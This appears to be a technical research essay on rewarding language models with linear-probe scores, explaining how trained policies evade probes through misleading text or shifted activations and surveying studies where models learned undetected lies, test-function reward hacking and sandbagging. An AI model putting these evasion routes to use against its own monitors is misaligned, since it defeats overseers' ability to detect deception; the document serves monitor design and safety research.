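Older results are mixed on whether a model uses the properties a probe can read from its activations. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) removed grammatical properties from the activations of BERT, an early language model, and examined the effect on its word predictions. How well a probe could read a property did not correlate with how much the predictions depended on it. But Belinkov describes a study in which nudging activations along a probe's gradient improved a model's choice between singular and plural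 verbs.

A common check deletes the probe's direction and measures how much the model's performance drops. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows why this can mislead. If the activation contains the property y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first entry, deleting that entry leaves (0, y). The old probe is now useless, but a refitted one reads y from the second entry with no loss. The drop in performance depends on which entry the model's later layers read, so its size doesn't show whether the model needed y. When Jiang instead removed directions one after another until linear probes fell to chance, two pretrained models lost 71 and 89 per cent of their accuracy on the task. They lost less than 3 per cent when the same number of random directions was removed. A policy under training could escape the old probe without losing any information if it stopped writing y in the first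 entry and kept it in the second.

Training can also change how a policy uses information that a probe can still decode. *Represented but misread* (2026) examined what models encode about who wrote a text, before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Probes on the text's tokens transferred with little loss. The difference appeared at the positions after the text, where the model forms its answer. An auditor who puts a fresh probe only on the text could therefore miss a change in how the policy uses what it has read. The forum post *A necessity check for linear safety probes* quotes a similar observation from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos, that the causal effects of individual features often changed over post-training.

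### The tests

Five measurements help to tell the four changes apart.

The auditor first collects independent labels, because the other tests depend on them. People, a text classifier or a stronger model label a sample of the policy's current outputs, and the share labelled bad shows whether behaviour improved. The labels are independent only if the reward did not use the same judge. The auditor then runs the old probe on the policy's current activations and compares its scores with the labels, checking both AUROC and the threshold.

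The auditor then fits a fresh probe to some of the labelled outputs and scores it on the rest. Holding some back is essential because, with four thousand entries in each activation, a linear probe can almost always fit a thousand training examples perfectly, even with random labels. Belinkov recommends a related control for properties of single words, in which researchers randomise the labels, fit a second probe to them, and subtract its accuracy from the original probe's.

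Researchers fit a held-out probe before training, unlike a fresh one, and keep it out of the reward. If the training probe gets worse and the held-out probe does not, the policy has probably adapted to the training probe's particular weights. If both get worse, the activations have changed more generally. Wehner and Fritz used two held-out probes and two fresh ones in this way.

In the last test, the original model reads the policy's new text, and the old probe scores the original model's activations. Only the text can change the scores, as with a frozen-copy reward.

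| Test | Better behaviour | Misleading text | Shifted activations | No linear trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent labels | fewer bad outputs | as many as before | as many as before | as many as before |
| Old probe on the policy | AUROC high | AUROC falls | AUROC falls, or only the threshold fails | AUROC near 0.5 |
| Fresh probe on the policy | AUROC high | AUROC usually high | AUROC high | AUROC near 0.5 |
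| Held-out probe on the policy | AUROC high | AUROC falls if it relies on the same wording | AUROC falls if the shift is general | AUROC near 0.5 |
| Old probe on the original model reading the new text | AUROC high | AUROC falls | AUROC high | AUROC high |

Real runs will often mix these patterns, but running the original model on the policy's outputs gives a rough estimate of how much each contributes. The estimate uses only outputs labelled dishonest and compares averages of the probe's weighted sum, w·h + b. For example, the average might be 1.5 for the original model on its own old lies, 1.1 for the original model reading the policy's new lies, and −0.6 for the policy on those same lies. The total fall is then 2.1, of which 0.4 comes from the change in text and 1.7 from the change in activations. This method works less well for honesty than for toxicity, because the original model cannot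 recognise a lie about a fact that only the policy has learned.

None of these measurements can show that the probe reward caused a change without a control run that uses the same training but leaves the probe out of the reward. In Wehner and Fritz's preference experiments, fresh probes did worst, with an AUROC of 0.77, on the model whose training signal came from a text classifier rather than a probe. Without that model for comparison, a reader might have blamed probe training for any drop in probe performance. Wehner and Fritz ran each experiment only once, however, and call the results noisy.

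### A worked case

The probe from the two-number example has weights (1, −1) and no shift. Suppose a policy gives the same four answers, word for word, before and after training, and two of them are lies.

| Answer | Activations before | Old probe before | Activations after | Old probe after | Fresh probe after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie A | (2, 1) | 0.73 | (5, 3) | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Lie B | (4, 1) | 0.95 | (3, 6) | 0.05 | 0.95 |
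| Honest C | (1, 2) | 0.27 | (1, 2) | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Honest D | (0, 3) | 0.05 | (0, 2) | 0.12 | 0.02 |

Before training, both lies score above both honest answers, so the old probe's AUROC is 1. After training, lie A still scores above both honest answers but lie B scores above neither, so the AUROC is 0.5. The average score over all four answers falls from 0.50 to 0.33, which would look like progress on a training chart. A fresh probe with weights (1, 1) and a shift of −6 separates the answers perfectly. The text is identical, so running it through the original model would give the old scores again, which means the activations have shifted.

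Auditors can recover from this by fitting the new probe, if they have the labels. Further training with the old probe would make lie B more common, because that probe now penalizes it less than either honest answer. Resetting the threshold wouldn't help, because the old probe would still rank the answers in the wrong order.

### Where the tests run out

The tests only work if somebody can label the outputs. A text classifier can easily do this for toxicity, but for deception the labels may not exist. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently call strategic deception, a systematic attempt to make somebody believe something false in order to achieve an outcome. A model trained to answer wrongly whenever a user is called Alice may only be following a learned reflex, and one told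 to play a deceptive character may only be following instructions. A prompt can also change what a model represents as true. When Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to convince it otherwise, so its false statements about its identity may not have been lies.

Labelling from the written reasoning avoids some of this ambiguity, since a model that writes out a plan to deceive leaves little doubt. But this method labels deception as honest when the model doesn't write it out, so a probe trained on these labels may detect only deception that the model puts into words. Smith and colleagues say that nobody can yet test whether detectors built on simple cases work on serious ones, but they do not claim that such detectors will fail.

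Successful training also leaves few bad outputs to test a probe on. If 1 per cent of a policy's outputs are still bad, a sample of 1,000 contains about ten of them. With only ten, a single bad output that moves from the top of the ranking to the bottom lowers the AUROC by 0.1. Fitting a fresh probe takes far more bad outputs. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* used 750 harmful completions, and collecting that many at a rate of 1 per cent would mean labelling about 75,000 outputs. A low AUROC from a fresh probe might therefore mean that the trace of bad behaviour has gone from the activations, or only that there were too few examples to find it.

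The usual workaround is to fit the fresh probe to staged examples, such as lies the model is instructed to tell. It is uncertain how well such a probe detects natural misbehaviour, even before any training against it. In the same study, a probe fitted to staged lies from the open model Qwen3-14B reached an AUROC of 0.99 on other staged lies, but only 0.73 on MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict their own stated beliefs. If a fresh probe still scores 0.99 on staged lies after training, that score is therefore rather weak evidence about other lies, though it is good evidence about staged ones.

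Some of the gap may come from words that reveal which examples are staged. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tested probes for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. Their AUROC was 0.89 when the text contained evidence of the behaviour, such as instructions or written reasoning, and 0.51 on models trained to sandbag without mentioning it. Fresh probes can have the same weakness. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, one model learned to answer a request for bomb-making instructions with a recipe for a "bomb dish". A fresh harmfulness probe still gave its highest scores to the word "bomb". The paper treats this as a sign that the harmful concept remains detectable, but a probe that had only learned the word would produce the same result.

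## Whether a reward can push on the activations themselves

A policy can lower its probe score by writing something different, or by writing the same thing with different activations. Only the first can improve its output. How strongly training favours each depends on how the score is used to update the weights, and a short derivation is enough to work this out for the usual form of reinforcement learning.

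### The two terms of the gradient

Let θ stand for the policy's weights, π(y) for the probability that the policy writes completion y, and h(y) for the activations it computes on y. Both π and h depend on θ. With live reading, the reward is r(h(y)), where r applies the probe to the activations and, for an unwanted property, flips the sign. Training tries to maximise the average reward

J = E[r(h(y))] = Σ π(y) · r(h(y))

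Here E means the average over completions that the policy samples, and the sum runs over every possible completion. The gradient ∇J lists how fast J changes with each weight. Because the weights affect both factors in the sum, the product rule gives two terms:

∇J = Σ ∇π(y) · r(h(y)) + Σ π(y) · ∇r(h(y))

No computer can sum over every possible completion. But ∇π equals π · ∇log π, so both sums can be rewritten as averages over samples:

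∇J = E[r(h(y)) · ∇log π(y)] + E[∇r(h(y))]

The first average, the policy term, changes what the policy writes by making high-reward completions more probable. The second, the activation term, takes each completion as given and changes how the network represents it. *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015) gives this two-term formula for any parameter that affects both the sampling and the quantity inside the average.

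Ordinary policy-gradient training computes only the policy term. *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) introduced the method as REINFORCE, which changes each weight in proportion to (r − b) · ∇log π(y), where b is a baseline such as the recent average reward. Williams proved that with a constant learning rate the average update points along the gradient of expected reward. The proof assumes that the reward for a given input and output comes from a fixed distribution. Live reading breaks this assumption, because the same completion can score 0.7 now and 0.3 after a thousand updates. REINFORCE still follows the policy term in this case, but that term is no longer the whole gradient of J.

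In code, the difference can be a single line. Schulman and colleagues show that a program gets the full gradient by differentiating the sum of two terms, log π(y) times the reward, with the reward held constant, and the reward itself. If the program treats the reward as a constant everywhere, which programmers call detaching it, the second term contributes no gradient and only the policy term remains.

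### A worked example

Suppose a policy writes bad text with probability p = 0.4 and good text otherwise. The probe's reading is s = 2 on the bad text and 0 on the good text. The reward is minus the reading, so the expected reward is J = −p·s = −0.8. Assume for now that training can adjust s and p separately, and write p = σ(u), where the logit u can be any number.

The full gradient on s is −p = −0.4, so training that includes the activation term lowers the reading on the bad text. The full gradient on u is −s·p(1 − p) = −2 × 0.24 = −0.48, so training also makes the bad text less likely.

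The policy-gradient estimate multiplies the reward by the derivative of the sampled text's log-probability with respect to each parameter. For u, that derivative is 1 − p = 0.6 when the policy writes the bad text and −p = −0.4 when it writes the good text. Williams derives the same "outcome minus probability" rule for simple random units. The estimate for u is therefore −1.2 in 40 per cent of samples and 0 in the rest, which averages to −0.48, the correct value. Neither text's log-probability depends on s, so the estimate for s is 0 in every sample, not only on average. Subtracting the average reward, −0.8, as a baseline changes neither the average estimate for u nor the zero estimates for s.

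With a learning rate of 1, a single step does the following:

| | Before | Policy term only | Both terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of bad text | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Reading on bad text | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Average reading | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.47 |

Training with both terms lowers the average reading faster, but it also shrinks the gap between the readings on bad and good text, which is what discourages the bad text. After 11 steps, the chance of bad text is about 12 per cent and its reading has dropped just below 0, the reading on good text. From then on the bad text gets the higher reward, and training makes it more common. After 11 steps with the policy term alone, the chance is about 5 per cent and still falling, and the reading is still 2. The figures depend on s and u changing at the same rate, but the activation term always weakens the policy term as s approaches the good text's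 reading.

The frozen-probe runs of *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* included the activation term, and the probe readings on harmful completions fell in the same way.

### The dispute over detached probes

The worked example suggests that detaching the probe protects the activations. A 2026 forum post disputed this, arguing that reinforcement learning exists for problems with no usable gradient, so blocking the gradient through the probe wouldn't stop the policy from learning to fool it. According to the post, if a network has learned to exploit a term in its loss, moving that term into the reward would only slow the exploitation. The author added that slower training isn't clearly safer, because it also weakens the pressure against lying and gives the policy more time to explore.

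The post's author imagined a probe so good that only one in 10,000 of the policy's samples is a lie that it misses. The author thought this was still too many, since reinforcement learning has taught models to do things they would almost never have done in 10,000 tries before training. A run that samples a million completions would contain about 100 lies that the probe misses.

One reply was that training against a detached probe optimises the policy and affects the internal representations only indirectly. The author answered that the policy is the neural network, including its activations. A defender of the reply then gave a counterexample that distinguishes the policy from its activations.

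A policy's weights can change so that the residual stream holds Rh instead of h, where R is a rotation, while every output probability stays the same. Every weight matrix that writes to the stream now applies R to its output, and every matrix that reads from the stream undoes R first. Every feature then lies along a different direction. For instance, suppose h = (2, 1) and a later layer computes v·h with v = (1, 2), which gives 4. A quarter turn sends (a, b) to (−b, a), so h becomes (−1, 2), v becomes (−2, 1), and v·h is still 4. The old probe, with weights (1, −1), now gives −3 instead of 1, so its score after the sigmoid falls from 0.73 to 0.05.

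If the rotation happens gradually, log π(y) stays constant throughout for every completion y. The policy term is an average of r · ∇log π(y), so it has no component in the direction of the rotation, whatever the reward is. Policy-gradient training therefore can't push the model toward the rotation, even though the rotation would raise the reward. The activation term can, because r changes during the rotation.

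In the worked example, reinforcement learning with a detached probe never lowers s, however long it runs, so it doesn't simply reach the same optimum more slowly. The forum post is right that a policy can still learn to write lies that the probe misses, because the policy term rewards them directly. Its author also conceded that gradient descent and reinforcement learning can reach very different solutions. Schulman and colleagues partly support the point about speed. They note that estimates like the policy term are usually noisier than direct gradients, often by more as the number of sampled variables grows, and a long completion contains many sampled tokens.

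### Nothing holds the old probe in place

A task reward that depends only on the text doesn't change under the rotation, and neither does the KL penalty, which compares output probabilities. So if something else rotates the activations away from the old probe, nothing in the training objective rotates them back, and the probe can become unreliable.

The optimiser could move a network a little along a rotation even though the true gradient in that direction is zero, because common optimisers rescale each entry of the gradient separately. For example, a gradient of (1, 1) has no component along the direction (1, −1), but if the optimiser halves the second entry, the step becomes (1, 0.5), which does have one.

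Exact rotations are a special case. Most changes to a network's weights alter both the text and the activations, so a detached reward can affect the probe's input in several indirect ways.

### Three indirect routes

In a real network, the same weights influence both the reading s and the logit u, which the worked example treated as separate. Suppose raising a certain weight by 1 raises u by 1 and s by k. A policy-gradient step of −0.48 on that weight then changes s by −0.48k. If k is 0.5, the reading falls from 2 to 1.76, and if k is −0.5, it rises to 2.24. The step is the same size in both cases because k doesn't enter the policy term. The reading changes as a side effect, in a direction the reward doesn't determine.

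The reward can still favour lies whose activations happen to drift in a way that lowers the probe's reading. Suppose the policy tells two lies equally often, and the probe reads 2 on both. Drift then moves the first to 3 and the second to 1, leaving the average at 2. The policy term now penalises the first lie more than the second, so the second becomes relatively more common and the average reading over lies falls towards 1. This happens even though no update was designed to lower the reading on any particular text.

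A reward can have a substantial effect on activations. When Gupta and Jenner (2025) directly rewarded evading the probe in *RL-Obfuscation*, most of the effect came from changes in the text, but part of it remained when the text was held fixed.

A language model computes its activations at each token from the preceding text, including its own earlier words. If a policy writes a misleading justification before a false claim, the activations on the claim may differ from what they would have been without the justification. The policy term can directly reinforce writing such justifications, because they are part of the sampled text. This is why the forum post describes activations as a consequence of the policy's actions as well as a cause.

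This route could matter a great deal for probes that depend on what the model writes. In *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, filtering out tokens that revealed the behaviour, such as system prompts or written reasoning, lowered AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting. A policy that learned to leave such reasoning out of its output might get some of the same effect, but the study only filtered text for existing models and didn't train a policy against the probes.

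**Choosing checkpoints or settings.** Choosing between checkpoints by probe score can favour shifted activations, because the checkpoints have different weights. Policy-gradient training instead compares different texts written with the same weights. Suppose a developer saves ten checkpoints that behave equally well, but drift makes their probe scores on the same bad text vary independently, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.3. The lowest score will on average be about 0.46 below the mean, so the checkpoint with that score looks better although its behaviour is no different. The same happens when a developer tries several learning rates or random seeds and picks the run with the best probe score. Detaching the probe in the training code doesn't prevent this, but choosing by a measure unrelated to the probe does.

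### How far activations drift without a probe in the reward

Training with a reward that doesn't use a probe can show how much drift comes from shared weights alone. In September 2026, Ravulapalli and Chadha published measurements on checkpoints of Olmo-3-7B, an open model that its developers had trained with reinforcement learning to write code. They used a probe to predict, from the model's activations, which word the prompt had paired with a given name. The probe's accuracy was 0.864 before the coding training. When they kept the probe frozen, its accuracy fell at every successive checkpoint they measured, ending at 0.714. A probe refitted at each checkpoint had a final accuracy of 0.792.

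Refitting therefore recovered 0.078 of the 0.150 that the frozen probe lost. Ravulapalli and Chadha caution that their comparison doesn't separate rotation from lost information, so the recovered share isn't necessarily all rotation, nor the remaining 0.072 all lost information. In a different test on the same series of checkpoints, a refitted probe showed no clear trend, even as the model's own accuracy at recalling pairs fell from 0.590 to 0.510 over 2,400 steps. The measurements also cover only one training run, and a property as specific as word pairing may drift differently from honesty.

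The forum post *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* measures the activations more directly. Its author trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small open model, on arithmetic with a reward for correct answers, then ran the original and trained versions on identical text. Training had changed the weights by only about 0.03 per cent. The change in activations was close to zero at the start of the network and grew with depth to about 25 per cent by the last layer. Random weight changes of the same size changed the deep activations roughly a hundredth as much.

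Those shifts were also concentrated in a few directions: in the early and middle layers, one direction accounted for 40 to 50 per cent of the change, and the top five for 60 to 77 per cent. How much such a shift affects a probe depends on the angle between the shift and the probe's weights, and the AUROC falls only if the shift along the weights differs between texts. The experiment didn't measure this, and it was a single run on one small model.

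The harm to a probe varies widely. Yeung and Ramaswamy found a loss of only 0.029 AUROC in their arithmetic-puzzle study, while *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that the performance of probes matched to a model fell almost to chance within 1,500 further training steps.

Probes have been tested in a wider range of cases under ordinary fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example texts. Duan found that about one in seven frozen probes had an AUROC below 0.70 after fine-tuning, although all had started at 0.75 or higher. In a smaller check of 12 cases, probes on the model's responses lost 0.082 AUROC, compared with 0.030 for probes on the prompts. This is a concern for probe rewards, which usually score responses. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, standard probes on a three-billion-parameter model lost roughly 8 to 10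 AUROC points after the model learned to refuse more requests.

Most of this damage can be repaired, and retraining is not the only way. Duan also repaired the old probes without new labels by running the same unlabelled text through both versions of a model and fitting a matrix that maps the new activations back to the old ones. This worked in all 111 cases that needed repair. A repair counted as successful if it recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or brought AUROC back above 0.70.

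Simple algebra explains why a linear probe can recover from some kinds of drift completely. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* describes the representations it compares as differing by an affine map, which multiplies the activations by a matrix A and adds a constant vector c. If h′ = Ah + c and A is invertible, then

w·h + b = w·A⁻¹(h′ − c) + b

The right-hand side is still a weighted sum of the new activations plus a constant, so a linear probe on h′ can reproduce every score the old probe gave on h. However, Duan's repairs worked after training that gave the model no incentive to fool the probe. A policy trained against a probe might change in ways that no single matrix can undo.

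### Reading a frozen copy instead

If the probe reads a frozen copy of the original model, the policy can change its reward only by changing its text. The reward becomes r(h₀(y)), where h₀(y) are the copy's activations on the policy's text y. Training never changes the copy, so a given text gets the same score throughout training, as Williams's proof requires. The gradient of r(h₀(y)) with respect to the policy's weights is therefore zero for any given text, leaving only the policy term. The policy's own activations may still drift, without affecting the reward.

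In a forum discussion of these designs, one participant ranked a frozen copy second, behind the separation of beliefs and values that Byrnes describes, and ranked passing a gradient through the probe last. This order matches the derivation for activations. It is less informative about the text, because using a frozen copy does not weaken the policy term. For example, written reasoning can still mislead a copy that reads it, although a developer could give the copy only the final answer.

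Prasad and colleagues trained a policy with reward probes that read a frozen copy of the original model, then tested whether the policy's own activations had moved away from those probes. They had the probes choose the best of 32 attempts to fix each factual error, first using the original model's activations and then using the trained policy's. The success rates were essentially the same, although the researchers had thought the probes might do worse on the policy. They concluded that after training they could run the policy alone instead of keeping both models in memory.

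The result fits the prediction that a frozen-copy reward puts no direct pressure on the policy's activations. But it comes from one random seed and 360 training steps, and choosing among 32 corrections is a narrower test than detecting false statements in general. Prasad and colleagues also say the policy might learn to evade the probe with further optimisation.

A probe that reads a frozen copy of the policy has no access to the policy's own computation. At the start of training the copy and the policy are identical, so the copy's activations on a text match those the policy had while writing it. As the policy learns, the two diverge, and the probe misses lies about facts that only the policy has learned.

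Probing a frozen copy also can't help answer Nanda's question about whether a model did something for the right reasons. The copy computes the same activations for any two policies that write the same text, so only probing the policies' own activations could distinguish them.

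## What the policy learns when reward acts only through its text

Even when a policy can raise its reward only by writing different text, training reinforces both better answers and bad answers that the probe scores too highly. Which kind becomes dominant depends on how often the policy writes each at the start, how much reward each receives, and how strong the KL penalty is.

### When gaming beats improving

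Let π₀ be the reference policy. If every text y has a fixed reward r(y), the policy that maximises average r − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) is

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof takes one substitution. Rearranging the formula gives log π₀(y) = log π*(y) + log Z − r(y)/β. Putting this into the objective cancels the rewards and leaves

β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

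Only the second term depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so the best choice is π = π*.

To compare good answers with bad answers that the probe misses, divide one probability by the other. Z cancels, and the bad answers end up more common if

Δ/β > ln(π₀(good) / π₀(bad))

where Δ is the extra reward that a missed bad answer earns over a good one. Suppose good answers start at 10 per cent and missed bad answers at 0.01 per cent. Good answers are then 1,000 times as common, so the bad ones win only if Δ/β exceeds ln(1000), about 6.9. With an extra reward of 0.5, they lose at β = 0.1, where Δ/β is 5, and win at β = 0.05, where it is 10.

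| Good at start | Missed bad at start | Extra reward Δ | β | Bad answers per good answer at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01% | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| 10% | 0.01% | 0.5 | 0.05 | 22 |
| 10% | 0.001% | 0.5 | 0.05 | 2.2 |
| 10% | 0.01% | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.5 | 0.1 | 15 |

A better probe misses fewer bad answers, but the extra reward needed to offset this grows only logarithmically. At β = 0.05, cutting the misses to a tenth still leaves bad answers about twice as likely as good ones. Halving the extra reward does more, because it halves the exponent. The last row shows that if the policy rarely finds a good answer, bad ones are more likely even under the stronger KL penalty.

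The source of the extra reward depends on how the probe's score is used. If the score is subtracted from a task reward, a bad answer that the probe misses can earn more because it scores higher on the task, as when a lie pleases the user. If the probe's score is the whole reward, the extra comes from the probe's own errors, such as scoring a wrong answer 0.99 and a right one 0.45.

The formula describes the best possible policy. A short training run may not reach it, because training can reinforce only what the policy samples. The formula also assumes that each text's reward stays fixed, but the reward may change if the probe reads the activations of the policy being trained.

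### A correctness probe as the whole reward

In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) rewarded a policy only with a probe's score. Their study, a Stanford course project, used the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B and the arithmetic puzzle Countdown. Each puzzle gives three or four whole numbers and a target, and the model must write an equation that uses every number once and equals the target. A program scores a correct equation 1, a readable but wrong one 0.1 and anything else 0.

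They first trained the model on the program's score for 100 steps. They then fitted a linear probe to the activations at the token that ends the model's reasoning, to predict whether the answer will be correct. The probe's AUROC on new puzzles was 0.98.

Two further runs of 100 steps used the probe's score as the reward instead of the program's. Run A started from the model trained on the program's score, and run B started from an earlier version trained only to imitate example solutions. The KL coefficient β was 0.001. Yeung and Ramaswamy do not mention refitting the probe. It read activations from a copy of the policy that the training code reloaded from the latest checkpoint each round, so those activations could change even though the probe's weights did not.

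| Step | Run A, probe | Run A, program | Run B, probe | Run B, program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.19 |
| 40 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.22 |
| 60 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.99 | 0.17 |

In run A, the probe's score rose slightly over the first 30 steps with no lasting gain in accuracy, and then the score and accuracy diverged quickly. In run B, they diverged almost immediately.

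The paper labels the program's column "accuracy", but the figures appear to include partial credit for wrong equations. In a separate test after training, 7.3 per cent of run B's first answers were correct. Adding a tenth of a point for each wrong answer gives 0.166, the figure in the training log. The share of correct first answers fell from 55.0 to 23.6 per cent in run A and from 29.0 to 7.3 per cent in run B.

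Run B is the more troubling result for anyone who hopes that a policy will earn reward honestly if it can. Training on the program's score, with the same settings and number of steps, had taken the same starting model from 29 to 55 per cent. The policy could therefore have learned to solve more puzzles, which the probe would have rewarded, but it learned something easier.

The policy learned a style of writing. Yeung and Ramaswamy counted seven markers of tidy reasoning, such as numbered steps, "therefore" and statements that an answer works. In the model trained on the program's score, 15 per cent of samples had at least three markers, and the number of markers correlated with correctness at 0.32. The probe had evidently picked up on this correlation. After run B, every sample had at least three markers, and the correlation had dropped to 0.03. For example, when asked to make 25 from 62,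 58, 89 and 68, the policy laid out its steps neatly but answered (62 − 58) × (89 − 68), which equals 84.

Run A learned to ramble and give many answers, while run B learned to give one answer early. Both reached a score of 0.99. The probe therefore had at least two large weaknesses that its test on ordinary samples did not reveal, despite an AUROC of 0.98.

This is mostly misleading text, although shifted activations may have contributed. Yeung and Ramaswamy did not run the original model over the final texts, which would have separated the two effects. With β at 0.001, the KL penalty could hardly have prevented either. In the example with starting rates of 10 and 0.01 per cent, an extra reward of 0.007 would be enough to make the bad answers the more common kind.

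#### Whether the probe's direction became a control

Yeung and Ramaswamy also tested whether the policy used the direction the probe reads. They added a vector along that direction to the activations at the end of the reasoning and let the model finish its answer. They then compared its accuracy with its accuracy after adding a random vector of the same size. They ran the test before probe-reward training and again after run A. As a control, they repeated it after run A with a second direction, which also predicted correctness but was almost at right angles to the first.

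| Size of the added vector | Before: probe minus random | After run A: probe minus random | After run A: control minus random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −7.2 points | +4.1 points | −1.6 points |
| 1 | +2.1 points | +8.3 points | −1.5 points |
| 2 | −3.1 points | −5.2 points | 0.0 points |

They conclude that training turned a direction that only predicted correctness into one that partly controlled it. The evidence for this is thin. Each figure comes from about a hundred partial solutions, so the gap of 8.3 points is about eight answers, with a standard error of nearly 6 points if the samples are independent. Most of the gap also comes from the random vector lowering accuracy. Adding the probe's direction raised accuracy only from 23.7 per cent, with no added vector, to 25.3 per cent.

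#### Uses that give the probe less influence

The same probe was useful when nobody trained against it. Choosing the best of 16 answers by probe score raised accuracy from 54.9 to 67.0 per cent. When the model answered only the half of the puzzles where the probe was most confident, 98 per cent of its answers were correct.

Yeung and Ramaswamy then tried two ways of using the probe during training while keeping the program's score. One multiplied the two scores, so a wrong equation could earn at most 0.1 whatever its probe score. Accuracy on the first answer was 61.1 per cent, against 58.3 per cent for training on the program's score alone. Both figures come from a different evaluation from the one that gave 55.0 per cent. The other method drew eight samples for each puzzle and trained only on the four that the probe scored highest. Accuracy was 59.8 per cent, and the number of answers per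 sample halved, from 1.83 to 0.91. Neither gain in accuracy was statistically significant when they counted one sample per puzzle.

A third design would use the probe only to compute the baseline that training subtracts from the reward. Each answer's baseline would be the probe's average score on the other answers to the same puzzle. Because that average doesn't depend on the answer itself, subtracting it leaves the average update unchanged, and the policy gains nothing by fooling the probe. Yeung and Ramaswamy wrote the code but never ran the comparison.

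They conclude that a probe is safer the less it drives the updates. But all three designs rely for protection on a program that can tell right answers from wrong ones, and the case for probe rewards is strongest where no such program exists. The evidence of failure is also narrow. Tests on a 1.5-billion-parameter model confirmed that the probe is accurate and useful for selection, but both probe-reward runs and the steering tests used only the smaller model, one kind of puzzle and one training algorithm.

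### How good the detector has to be

The Countdown runs tested one probe at one KL setting. Cundy and Gleave (2025) varied both in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*. They built 65,000 examples in which a user asks an assistant about background information the assistant has been given. Each example pairs a truthful reply with a lie that contradicts the background. In one, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened.

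The researchers fitted a linear probe to Llama-3.1-8B's activations on 5 per cent of the examples and used it to flag suspected lies in the rest. Simulated labellers then chose between the two replies in each pair, valuing a lie that the probe missed at 2, the truth at 1 and a lie that it caught at −1. The probe had no other role. In the main experiments, a reward model learned from these choices, and the policy trained on the reward model's score. The policy could therefore exploit the probe only through the text it wrote, and only as far as the reward model had learned which lies the probe misses.

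A policy that lied without regard to the probe would do badly here. If the probe detects a share t of lies, a random lie earns an average reward of 2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t, which beats the truth only when t is below one third. Some policies were trained with GRPO, an algorithm that samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces the better ones. These policies lied in over 85 per cent of replies when the probe detected fewer than roughly 70 per cent of lies, so they must have learned to tell the kind of lie it missed.

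Training with a probe that caught more lies made the policy actually lie less. Llama lied in 22 per cent of its replies before this training. It lied in 8 per cent after training with a probe that caught 95 per cent of lies, but in 93 per cent after training with one that caught 57 per cent. GPT-4o judged which replies were lies, and it agreed with human labels 91 per cent of the time. Nearly all of the dishonest policy's replies scored below the probe's threshold, but many still scored well above truthful ones. An auditor could have caught many of them with a lower threshold, but would also have had more false alarms.

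Direct preference optimisation (DPO) was much safer. It learns from the fixed pairs and doesn't sample new answers, so training never rewards a new lie that the policy produces. Policies trained with DPO lied in under 25 per cent of replies at realistic detection rates. Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference to DPO's lack of exploration.

They also expect the detection rate needed for honesty to rise as models get better at learning. At high detection rates the labelled data contain few missed lies, so the reward model has little chance to learn what those lies have in common. To simulate a more capable reward model, they gave it the exact values 2, 1 and −1 to learn from. Policies then became honest only above a detection rate of about 75 per cent, instead of about 60. Policies with one, three and eight billion parameters showed no clear trend with size.

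#### Errors the policy can't learn

A monitor's detection rate before training only partly predicts how well it will work during training, because a policy can exploit only errors that follow a pattern. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, compared real monitors with artificial ones that made mistakes at random. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a loophole. The prompt named the function that would run the tests, and the model could pass by writing its own version of that function. Passing earned 3 points, code that compiled earned 0.5, and the model lost 3 points if the monitor flagged cheating. They ran each set-up ten times.

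Most runs with a real monitor ended in cheating, whether the monitor was a probe or a second language model acting as a judge. The probe was trained on examples of deception unrelated to programming, and its AUROC on this cheating was 0.84. Artificial monitors that were right 70 or 90 per cent of the time, with random errors, did as well as the real monitors or better, even when the real ones were at least as accurate before training.

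The judge more often passed cheating code that came with an explanation or printed test results, a pattern that was easy to learn. Explanations after the code appeared in 5 per cent of cheating answers when there was no monitor and in 29 per cent when the judge was in the reward. In the runs where Wong and colleagues checked, the judge's accuracy fell by 43 points over training, and the accuracy of three other judges not used in the reward fell by 30 to 34 points. Training on one detector may therefore make a different detector less reliable for auditing.

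### How much the KL penalty protects

Cundy and Gleave's results on KL strength fit the formula reasonably well. With a probe that caught about 68 per cent of lies, about 90 per cent of replies were undetected lies when β was below 0.05, and lying fell towards zero as β increased. At β = 0.001, the replies had collapsed into a template that opened with the same note of caution and filled in a few details from the context. At β = 0.1, the paper's usual setting, replies were varied and fluent.

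With a probe that caught about 91 per cent of lies, β mattered much less. This doesn't follow from the formula alone, because an extra reward of 1 at β = 0.1 gives a factor of e¹⁰, about 22,000, which should make even very rare lies common. Cundy and Gleave think the reward model never learned to recognise the few lies that the probe missed, so the policy never received that extra reward.

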